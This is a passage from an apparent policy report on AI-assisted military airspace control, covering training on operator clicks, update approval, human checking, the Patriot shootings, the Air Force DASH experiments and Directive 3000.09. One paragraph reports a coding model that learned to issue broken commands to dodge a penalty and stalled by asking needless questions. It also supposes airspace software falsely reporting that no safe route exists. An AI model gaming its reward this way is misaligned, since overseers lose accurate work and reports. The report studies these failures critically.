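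The Army's airspace tools have changed in response to soldiers' comments, but there is no public evidence that they train on the choices soldiers make in the software. Ballew writes that live feedback from the 4th Infantry Division improved RAMS from one exercise to the next, and he doesn't mention a model that trains on officers' choices. Potomac Officers Club's *Digital Modernization* reports that one goal for ASTARTE was to bring more Air Force battle managers into the "sprints", or short programming cycles. In this kind of work, users describe problems and programmers change the code.

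In another example from the U.S. Army, a helicopter unit's flight-planning software did not pass routes to Maven. Over several months, soldiers and Palantir staff developed a workaround that published the routes through TAIS in the airspace order. A tester can check such a change by sending one route and comparing the coordinates received with those sent.

The clearest example of a tool that does learn from acceptance and refusal is Flyways, a civilian program made by Air Space Intelligence that suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines. Kwon reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that Flyways learns from past conditions and the decisions dispatchers made in them. When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, the software prompts for a reason, such as the weather. The data also need filtering so that the software doesn't simply copy the dispatchers' habits.

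Dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Fortune (2021) reports that a dispatcher might refuse an efficient route out of caution, or because the FAA was likely to reject it, so the refused suggestions were not necessarily bad. The airline also expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the software, so the rate partly reflects how familiar they were with it.

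Mistakes matter less in airline routing than in a JAGIC. A poor suggestion from Flyways usually wastes fuel, and the FAA reviews the route before the aircraft flies it. Nobody reviews an artillery clearance after the JAGIC has given it. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence also works with the US Army and Air Force, but it doesn't describe that work, so the article isn't evidence that any military tool learns as Flyways does.

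The U.S. Army's 2025 request for airspace software left room for such learning. The Army expected to keep ownership of the training data and said it might give companies representative data from operations.

### How a click becomes training data

Companies that make tools for programmers have published more detail about this process. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a plug-in that suggests the next piece of code. The plug-in records "true" if the programmer accepts the suggestion, and "false" if ten seconds pass or the programmer types something else. Training then makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely.

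An airspace display could use the same rule, but an officer who spent ten seconds answering the radio would mark a good route as bad.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on users' choices, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor reports that one retrained version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Some of that increase may have come from leaving out doubtful suggestions. This is welcome in a code editor, but airspace software trained to get its suggestions accepted might leave out an unfamiliar route that was better than the usual one.

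A model can also learn to avoid penalties without doing better work. According to daily.dev's summary of a later Cursor project, a coding model learned to issue broken commands because doing so avoided a penalty. It also put off making changes by asking needless questions. If airspace software were penalised for every refused route, it might learn to report that no safe route existed whenever the choice was close.

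A headquarters would also have far less data than Cursor. At 100 proposals a day, it would need about 11,000 years to match the number of requests Cursor receives in one day. With so few examples, each wrong label would have more influence on the system.

### Why acceptance is a poor label

Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 10 of them flawed. The operator rejects four of the flawed ones and accepts everything else. The record then contains 96 "good" labels, of which six, or about 6 per cent, are wrong.

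Those six errors are flaws that this operator tends to miss, so the 90 correct labels may not outweigh them as they might outweigh six unrelated errors. For example, all six may have involved outdated drone positions, which the operator missed because the display did not show the age of the reports. Training would then reinforce the use of old positions while removing the four flaws that the operator could already catch.

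| Case | Flawed proposals per 100 | Flawed proposals rejected | Acceptance rate | Flawed proposals among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, careful operator | 10 | 4 | 96% | 6 of 96 |
| Original software, hurried operator | 10 | 1 | 99% | 9 of 99 |
| Software after retraining on the careful operator's choices | 6 | 0 | 100% | 6 of 100 |

The acceptance rate rises in both of the later cases. The hurried operator accepts more flawed proposals, which looks like stronger agreement in the record. After retraining, six in every hundred proposals are still flawed, but the operator sees nothing to reject. Because no obvious mistakes appear, the operator also has less reason to look for hidden ones.

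People can only judge the options on the screen. If the best option was another battery and the software never listed it, the officer may have accepted a recommendation only because it was the least bad one shown.

The record also lacks the outcomes of rejected options. If an officer refuses a shot because a drone seems too close, nobody learns whether the shell would have missed the drone. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be biased if doctors give the definitive test only to patients they select.

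Even the outcomes of accepted options reveal little, because most flawed clearances end without an accident. If one in 1,000 flawed clearances leads to a collision, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that none of the six in the example would.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the rare cases. If officers accept one in ten low night routes, each accepted route can count as ten. But if they refuse every such route, there are no accepted routes to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues find that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, and suggest filling some of the gaps with judgments that experts make consistently. If every experienced officer refuses a certain kind of route, a developer might treat those refusals as correct, though this fails if the officers all share the same misconception.

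Disagreement between officers can also help. If one officer clears shots that another would refuse, the outcomes of those shots give some evidence about the cases the second officer turned down. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but warns that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong. In a JAGIC, the officers' cases would have to be comparable, and they might not be if one officer worked days and the other worked nights.

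### Getting better labels

A developer can keep the clicks without treating them as correct answers. Each record should include the options on the screen, the tracks behind them, the officer's reason and the time taken to decide, so that reviewers can tell a two-second approval from one that took a minute. Experts can review the case later, with the full recording and no time pressure, and the developer then uses their verdict as the label instead of the click. They should reach it before they see what the officer chose, so that they don't simply agree.

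Experts won't have time to review everything, so they can audit a random sample. In the earlier example, reviewers who check 20 of the 96 accepted proposals have a 24 per cent chance of missing all six flawed ones. If the same pattern continues for five days and they check 20 each day, the chance of finding none falls below 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every flaw they see. The sample has to be random because reviewing only the cases that drew complaints would leave out the flaws that nobody noticed.

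Simulated replay can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Developers take the recorded tracks, insert the route or shot that the officer rejected, and calculate whether it would have kept a safe distance from other traffic. This works well for a shell that would have been in the air for 50 seconds, but less well for a new helicopter route, because other pilots might have responded to it. Cursor has the same difficulty with its coding model and finds the user much harder to simulate than the computer.

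Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that without some randomness, a system that learns from partial outcomes may never try the alternatives. No commander should clear a doubtful shot just to collect data, but if two routes both pass every safety check, the software can choose at random which to list first. Developers can then measure how often officers accept a route just because it is at the top.

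### Who should approve an update?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Retraining weakens that argument because the evidence came from the old model. The retrained model may handle crossing drones better but make new mistakes with slow helicopters. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests and also test the cases that prompted the change.

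Computers can repeat many of those tests overnight, but people adjust more slowly. If officers have learned that the software handles one valley badly, an update can make that knowledge wrong, and they may not notice for weeks. Cursor's coding project produces a new version every five hours. If airspace software changed that often, no airspace cell could learn the weaknesses of each version.

The Army wants to make changes quickly. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes Welch as wanting developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge". This means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples, using computers with the units in the field. Heininger adds that a model is only as good as the data it receives.

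Welch said at Ivy Sting 2 that the Army could bring new software into its approved environment in days, a process that used to take nearly a year. He was describing cybersecurity checks, which can show that a program is safe to connect to the network but not that its routes keep aircraft apart. He did not say who would approve a model after soldiers had fine-tuned it.

The US Navy has more experience with fast updates, through its software for detecting sea mines. In a 2023 exercise, the software's developers collected sensor data, trained new models and deployed them, according to ExecutiveBiz. Tom's Hardware reports a later $99.7 million contract to cut the time for such updates from months to days. The process includes checking a retrained model before it returns to service, according to DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO*.

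Mine detection is easier to test than airspace control. Developers can run a new detector on old sonar images and compare its results with the known ones. An airspace model changes the traffic by moving aircraft, so old recordings do not show all the effects it would have.

The approval needed for a change should depend on what the change could do. A unit could widen a safety margin or close a zone on its own authority if testers had already checked the software across that range of settings. Retraining a model should need approval from a test team independent of both the developer and the unit, because the developer wants to release the update and the unit supplied the choices the model learned from. The airspace control authority should also have to agree, since a division's new model could put another service's jets at risk. The division commander would then decide when to install it.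 The unit should keep the previous version ready, and neighbouring headquarters need to know which version each of them is using.

This process would slow changes made in the field. If a model starts failing during a battle, the commander can switch it off at once and use the engineered checks until a tested replacement arrives.

### What operators need to know

Officers who use the software still need to understand airspace control without it. Braszko and Marvel want Army leaders and planners to have a working knowledge of its basic processes. An officer who has never traced a shell's path by hand will struggle to notice when the path on the screen is wrong.

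Officers also need to know where this program is weak. They should be able to find out which aircraft it cannot detect, how old each position is and what separation it is using. For a learned component, they need to know what kind of traffic it was trained on and what changed in the last update. A list of known failures would help more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. For example, officers could learn that the model often confuses small drones with birds beyond two kilometres, then practise on recordings of those mistakes.

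Operators must also be able to explain the risk to others. In *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026), Ellis says that communications troops should help the commander understand the risk of each data link and then let the commander accept it. An airspace officer has a similar job when the commander wants to fire but half the small drones are missing from the screen.

*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a planned eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators that concentrates on practical use. The article does not mention the system's limits or what to do when it fails. Instructors were still developing the course, so they may have added both, but eight hours leaves little time to practise handling failures once soldiers have learned the menus.

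### Keeping manual skills

Aviation researchers have studied how years of supervising automation affect people's skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

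The sample was small and consisted of airline pilots, not airspace officers. But clearing a shot is much more like the pilots' mental tasks than like handling the controls, because the officer has to remember who is flying where, work out what will happen next and notice when a report doesn't fit. If those skills fade in the same way, officers may still know how to use the radio and map but be slow to build a picture of the traffic from them.

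After its analysis found more errors in manual handling, the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. An airspace cell could similarly turn the software off for part of an exercise and clear missions with the airspace order, a map and a radio. Instructors should measure missed conflicts as well as time taken, and test officers again after a few months to learn how often they need practice. Officers can also practise during ordinary work by predicting the main conflicts before the software displays them.

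The exercise should include reducing traffic. On Ballew's figures for RAMS, after a failure, a cell that handles one mission at a time could clear only about a ninth as many missions, and probably fewer if its staff hadn't practised. Staff therefore need to know which drones to land and which fire missions to delay, and drone crews need to know what will happen when the order comes.

An Alaska Airlines manager told Skift (2021) that dispatchers could continue their work if Flyways stopped making recommendations. They had done the job without it for years. Officers who join a JAGIC after the software arrives won't have that experience unless the Army gives it to them in training.

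Manual skill also affects the quality of the training data. An officer who can't judge a route unaided can't provide a useful label for it, and will tend to accept whatever the software proposes. To measure how much the software helps, developers also need people who can still do the job without it. In the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, on matching weapons to targets, developers first watched crews work without machine assistance. Air University reports that the final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of the crews' work with and without the software.

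## Can an operator catch the system's mistakes?

When airspace software proposes a shot, an officer may have to approve it before the battery fires. This approval protects a nearby helicopter only if the officer can recognize that the shot is unsafe and stop it. To do so, the officer needs time, information from outside the software, enough skill to judge the case, and the authority to refuse.

### What a useful check requires

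An officer who checks 60 clearances an hour has 60 seconds for each. That might be enough to read the mission, look at the shell's arc on the map, check the age of the nearby tracks and radio one drone crew. At 600 clearances an hour, the officer has six seconds for each, which is enough to read the mission and click but not to make the other checks.

Even 60 seconds is optimistic, because requests come in bunches. If 60 requests an hour arrive at random and each check takes 45 seconds, the officer is busy three quarters of the time. In queueing theory, the average wait before a check begins is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of time the officer is busy and s is the length of a check. That comes to 0.75 × 45 / (2 × 0.25), or about 68 seconds. If each check took the full 60 seconds, the queue would keep growing.

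Ten officers could split 600 clearances and spend a minute on each. But each officer would also have to keep track of what the other nine had approved, because two clearances that are safe on their own can still conflict. The Army says RAMS saves time, which could allow longer checks if commanders don't use all of it for more fire missions.

Extra time doesn't help much if the officer checks only the software's own display. Suppose the officer receives ten unsafe proposals. Eight are based on wrong or missing tracks, and two have correct tracks but too small a safety margin. The officer might catch those two on the display, but the other eight would look safe. To catch them, the officer needs another source, such as a separate radar or a call to the drone's crew.

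Officers also need to be free to act on what they notice. In the Gettysburg shootings, the cease-fire order came minutes after staff had seen signs of the mistake. In a JAGIC, the simplest protection is a rule that the battery holds fire until someone resolves any doubt about the shot. Under that rule, however, soldiers under mortar fire may die while the battery waits.

### How a better machine can weaken its checker

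The numbers in this example are invented. An older program makes 1,000 proposals, 1 per cent of them unsafe, and its operator catches 70 per cent of the unsafe ones. Only 0.1 per cent of a newer program's proposals are unsafe, but its operator has got used to good advice and catches only 30 per cent of the unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe proposals per 1,000 | Share caught | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
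| Older program | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Newer program | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With the newer program, the number of unsafe shots falls by more than three quarters. But the operator now stops only 0.3 unsafe shots per 1,000 proposals, down from seven with the older program. At 100 proposals a day, the operator stops about one every 33 days. An army that counted only accidents would see an improvement and might not notice that the operator's check had nearly stopped working.

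If jamming pushed the newer program's error rate back up to 1 per cent and the operator still caught only 30 per cent of the errors, seven unsafe shots in every 1,000 proposals would get through, more than twice as many as with the older program. The improvement would also disappear if the army used the faster program to make ten times as many proposals.

Operators have an understandable reason to relax. Suppose they also refuse 5 per cent of safe proposals by mistake. With the older program, they would make about 50 mistaken refusals for every seven correct ones, so about one refusal in eight would stop an unsafe shot. With the newer program, only about one in 70 would, even if the operators stayed equally alert. An officer who keeps delaying the artillery needlessly will probably start to refuse less often.

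People also miss rare targets more often. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

### The US Air Force's experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has been comparing human planners with planning software in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first took place in Las Vegas that April, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked several tools together.

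These experiments tested battle management, which is broader than airspace control and includes choosing weapons for targets, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and arranging refuelling. A plan can therefore fail in DASH without any risk of a collision, so the scores don't measure how often airspace software would be wrong. They are better evidence of how quickly software can produce work for people to check.

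| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Battle management decisions | Seven times as fast with AI | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with people, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planning whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
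| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching weapons and planning | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one operator's estimate | No figure |

Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 2. The times in the table come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH. From these times, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in plans per second. But *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) cites Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, as saying that recommendations came 16 times as fast. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent using the software, but Collins doesn't explain the calculation.

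The two officers also described the quality of the software's plans differently. The Pentagon's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), states that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both descriptions could be right if the people's plans also had faults.

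As an example of what went wrong, Claude said the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors hallucinations, which usually means invented facts, but Claude was describing a fact the software had left out. An omission is probably harder for a checker to catch. An officer who reads that a squadron is at a certain base can look it up, but nothing on the screen shows that the software left out the weather.

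The number of solutions these tools produce also makes mistakes hard to catch. The Pentagon reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading one tool's solutions as fast as it produced them would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. If 30 per cent were invalid, as with the tool that scored 70 per cent, more than 1,800 would be bad. In practice, operators would look at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so they would depend on the ranking to keep the bad ones out.

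Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams tested their tools with American, Canadian and British operators in DASH 3. The evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent of the plans people made. But this compares the best tool with people's typical performance, and Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores.

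In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately stressed the operators and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. One operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents and unclassified data that only approximated the real figures. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all this data beforehand so its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

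He also said that his team saw no hallucinations. The tools worked from a defined set of facts, which makes hallucinations less likely. But 3 per cent of the best tool's plans were still invalid. The organisers introduced weather by hand, as closed airfields or delays, so DASH 3 was a limited test of the fault that Claude had described.

None of these accounts reports how many bad plans the operators caught. People under so much pressure that half their own plans were invalid might still recognise a bad plan, since judging a plan is often easier than writing one. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point, which is reasonable if the operator has time to find and fix the problems.

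MASH made checking more complicated by connecting three tools from different companies. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes one tool that identified objects that might need action, another that matched weapons to them and a third that produced plans. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. An operator who saw only the final plan would have to work back through three steps to find the error.

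Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. His estimate includes the effect of a week of practice as well as the software. The Air Force was still analysing the data. It ran another DASH in July 2026, which Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes as a test of recommending actions against targets and of planning. Researchers there collected data on the operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

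### What air traffic controllers do with automated advice

Researchers have run more tightly controlled experiments with civilian air traffic controllers. Their task is closer to airspace control, because the software finds two aircraft in conflict and suggests a change of course.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own style. Sixteen professional controllers resolved simulated conflicts. Later they received advice they believed came from software, but some of it was their own earlier solutions in disguise. They accepted these solutions more often than the other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them in 25 per cent of cases.

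To find out why, the researchers ran a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). People who solve the same conflict differently each time might reject their own earlier solution, but ten of the 14 solved a repeated conflict in the same general way all four times, so inconsistency could explain only some of the refusals. Prejudice against machines was another possible cause. In questionnaires, controllers were more favourable to advice from a human, but that part of the study had usable data from only four people. The effect of matching advice was small this time.

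A larger European experiment used machine learning to produce the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the controllers supervised software whose advice either matched their individual habits, matched the group's habits, or aimed for the best route regardless of habit.

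Thirty-six examples per person were too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers built each personal version from patterns they found in that controller's solutions rather than through training alone. An Army unit that wanted software to copy one officer's style would have the same shortage of data.

The kind of advice affected how often controllers accepted it and how strongly they agreed with it. Distance was particularly important, and controllers responded better to the optimised advice when it kept aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. An officer who usually keeps shells 500 metres from drones may therefore resist software that uses 200 metres, even if the commander has approved that distance.

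Acceptance is a poor measure of whether controllers catch mistakes, because they should reject bad advice. In the follow-up study, the researchers told controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. A controller who accepted every suggestion would have had no collisions. The experiments therefore show how to make controllers more likely to accept advice, but not whether they catch dangerous advice.

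Matching a controller's style might even make errors harder to catch, if controllers check familiar-looking routes less closely. Researchers could test this by hiding the same unsafe separation in familiar and unfamiliar routes and comparing how often controllers notice it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that optimised routes, by contrast, often look erratic to controllers, and that this reduces their trust. An officer who judges routes by how they look may reject a safe route that looks odd and accept a neat one that relies on outdated tracking data.

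### Automation bias in military tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from a human or from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

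The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake, so this is indirect evidence about soldiers. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on new software could leave them trusting it too much.

Some military users trust AI too little. The War Zone describes an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. In the same cell, one officer can approve everything while another ignores useful warnings.

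### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. Patriot's radar tracks objects in flight, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. The software used rules written by engineers, not a model trained on data.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them. They sent an identification signal to the aircraft and got no reply, so they fired. Both men aboard the Tornado died.

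The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to talk to their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet. The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

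The crew's training made them less likely to refuse to fire. It had concentrated on general threats, not on false alarms or the missiles that Iraq actually had. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

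On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot. Patriot had also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of these 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

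A human crew was in the loop when the battery fired at the Tornado, and they had the authority to refuse. But they had little time, no independent picture of the airspace and little training in recognising false alarms, so more authority alone would not have helped them identify the object as a jet.

### The arguments for and against human checking

The main argument for keeping a human check is that people have information that the software lacks. *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* describes interviews with controllers in Southern California about the unwritten knowledge they use in dangerous weather. It starts from the premise that a mathematically optimal solution may not be the best one once people have to carry it out. An airspace officer may similarly remember that a medical helicopter often leaves early, or hear over the radio that a drone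 crew is in trouble.

Critics reply that approval easily becomes a formality. An officer who has six seconds, sees only the software's display and has to justify every refusal will approve nearly everything. Approval then makes the officer responsible for the shot without making it any safer. It may also make the commander less careful, if he believes someone has checked the clearance. Hurried approvals can do further damage if developers use them as training data.

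Some people in the defence industry already treat the human check as temporary. Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, a company that makes counter-drone weapons, told a conference in September 2026 that people would begin "in the loop" but eventually move outside it. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports his argument that operators have to trust a system when they have only seconds to respond. Trusting the system lets an operator act faster but doesn't prevent the system's mistakes, and Epirus has a commercial interest in whether militaries accept Hiatt's argument.

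Each side is right about a different kind of error. People are poorly suited to rechecking the geometry, because a computer can repeat the calculation faster and without getting tired. They are more useful when they know something that isn't in the software's data. It would therefore make sense to have a separate program recheck the distances, and to give the officer time to consider whether the tracks and the system's picture of the situation are correct.

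### Ways to strengthen the check

An operator quoted by Collins says that most of the tools in DASH 2 explained their rankings. An explanation helps if it exposes a false assumption, such as a drone position that is two minutes old. But a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Westin and colleagues warn in their follow-up study that well-designed explanations can hide a system's errors.

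The European experiment with 34 controllers tested this remedy. The display showed only the suggested heading at the lowest level, added a diagram of the headings that other aircraft blocked at the middle level, and added a written explanation at the highest. Westin and colleagues' summary of the results lists effects of matching a controller's habits, but none of the added explanation. That is a reason not to expect much from explanations alone, although a study of whether controllers accept advice may miss a benefit that appears only when the advice is wrong.

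A display can also show the available options without favouring one. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes software for controllers that represents all the conflict-free manoeuvres available to an aircraft. It notes that few decision tools have reached real operations, partly because controllers couldn't see how they worked. With such a display, an officer could see that a proposed route was only just inside the safe region and choose one with more room. The safe region would still be wrong if the software had missed an aircraft.

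Officers can be asked to decide before they see the software's proposal, so that they can't simply agree with it. If the two answers differ, at least one of them needs to be rechecked. This takes longer, because the officer has to work through the whole problem.

The cell could have the officer answer before seeing the system's answer in a random sample of cases. Suppose an ordinary check takes 30 seconds and an unaided answer takes three minutes. If the officer answers first in one case out of ten, the average is 45 seconds (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 180). At 60 clearances an hour, that leaves a quarter of the officer's time free. At 600 an hour, the work would take at least eight officers. Urgent missions would have to be exempt, and mistakes may be most likely in those.

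**Planting known errors.** Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An airspace cell could plant unsafe proposals in the same way. Adding 20 to the newer program's 1,000 proposals in the earlier example would raise the unsafe share from one in 1,000 to about one in 49, which would give officers a reason to keep looking.

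Planting errors also makes it possible to estimate how often officers catch mistakes. If they catch 14 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. Catching 140 out of 200 would narrow that range to between 63 and 76 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including old tracks and missing drones. If they are all obvious, the cell will get a high score even if it would miss less obvious errors in real operations.

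A fake weapon planted on an X-ray screen to test a screener is harmless, but a false clearance planted to test an officer could reach a battery if the officer approved it and the safeguard failed. Planted errors are therefore safest in an exercise or a replay on a separate network. Testing there is less realistic, because officers know that nobody will fire.

The software could send only uncertain cases to people. If it handles 600 clearances an hour and refers the least certain 5 per cent, an officer receives 30 an hour and has two minutes for each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar proposal for electricity grids, in which an assistant warns operators in advance when it has little confidence in its actions.

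The method depends on the software being uncertain about the unsafe proposals. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, and the software refers 50 to an officer, including six of the ten. With two minutes for each, the officer might catch 90 per cent of the six. On average, 4.6 unsafe proposals would then get through: 0.6 that the officer missed and four that the software never referred. An officer who checked all 1,000 and caught 70 per cent of the unsafe ones would let only three through. Referral does better only if the full check catches less than 54 per cent, which is quite possible because the same total time allows only six seconds per case.

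False satellite positions are the obvious danger, because the software may be confident about them. The officer could also check ten randomly chosen confident cases an hour, which would leave 90 seconds for each of the 40 cases. In this example, four of the 950 confident proposals are unsafe, so the officer would come across one about every 24 hours of work. These checks would find errors too slowly to protect most of the aircraft involved, but they would alert the commander that the software's confidence was misplaced.

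## Do any rules require a human decision?

None of the main rules in force at the end of 2026 expressly requires a person to approve an airspace clearance. The closest American rule governs weapons, and it probably doesn't cover software that only reports whether the air is clear. Broader principles on military AI do cover such software and make people responsible for it, but they let each armed force decide when a person must approve its output.

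### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 has set US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its latest public edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

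Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 edition, like the first, doesn't clarify what level is appropriate. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition, notes that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. A commander might exercise enough judgement by choosing what type of target the weapon may attack, where and during which hours.

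One provision comes closer to requiring a human decision. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both approvals, with the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or to the environment where it is meant to operate requires a new review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers.

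Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, though they still have to go through realistic testing. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt from the review. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend as much on how the military intends to use it as on how it is built. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy.

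### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new edition shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

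The update was still pending in late July, and no public report of a new edition had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

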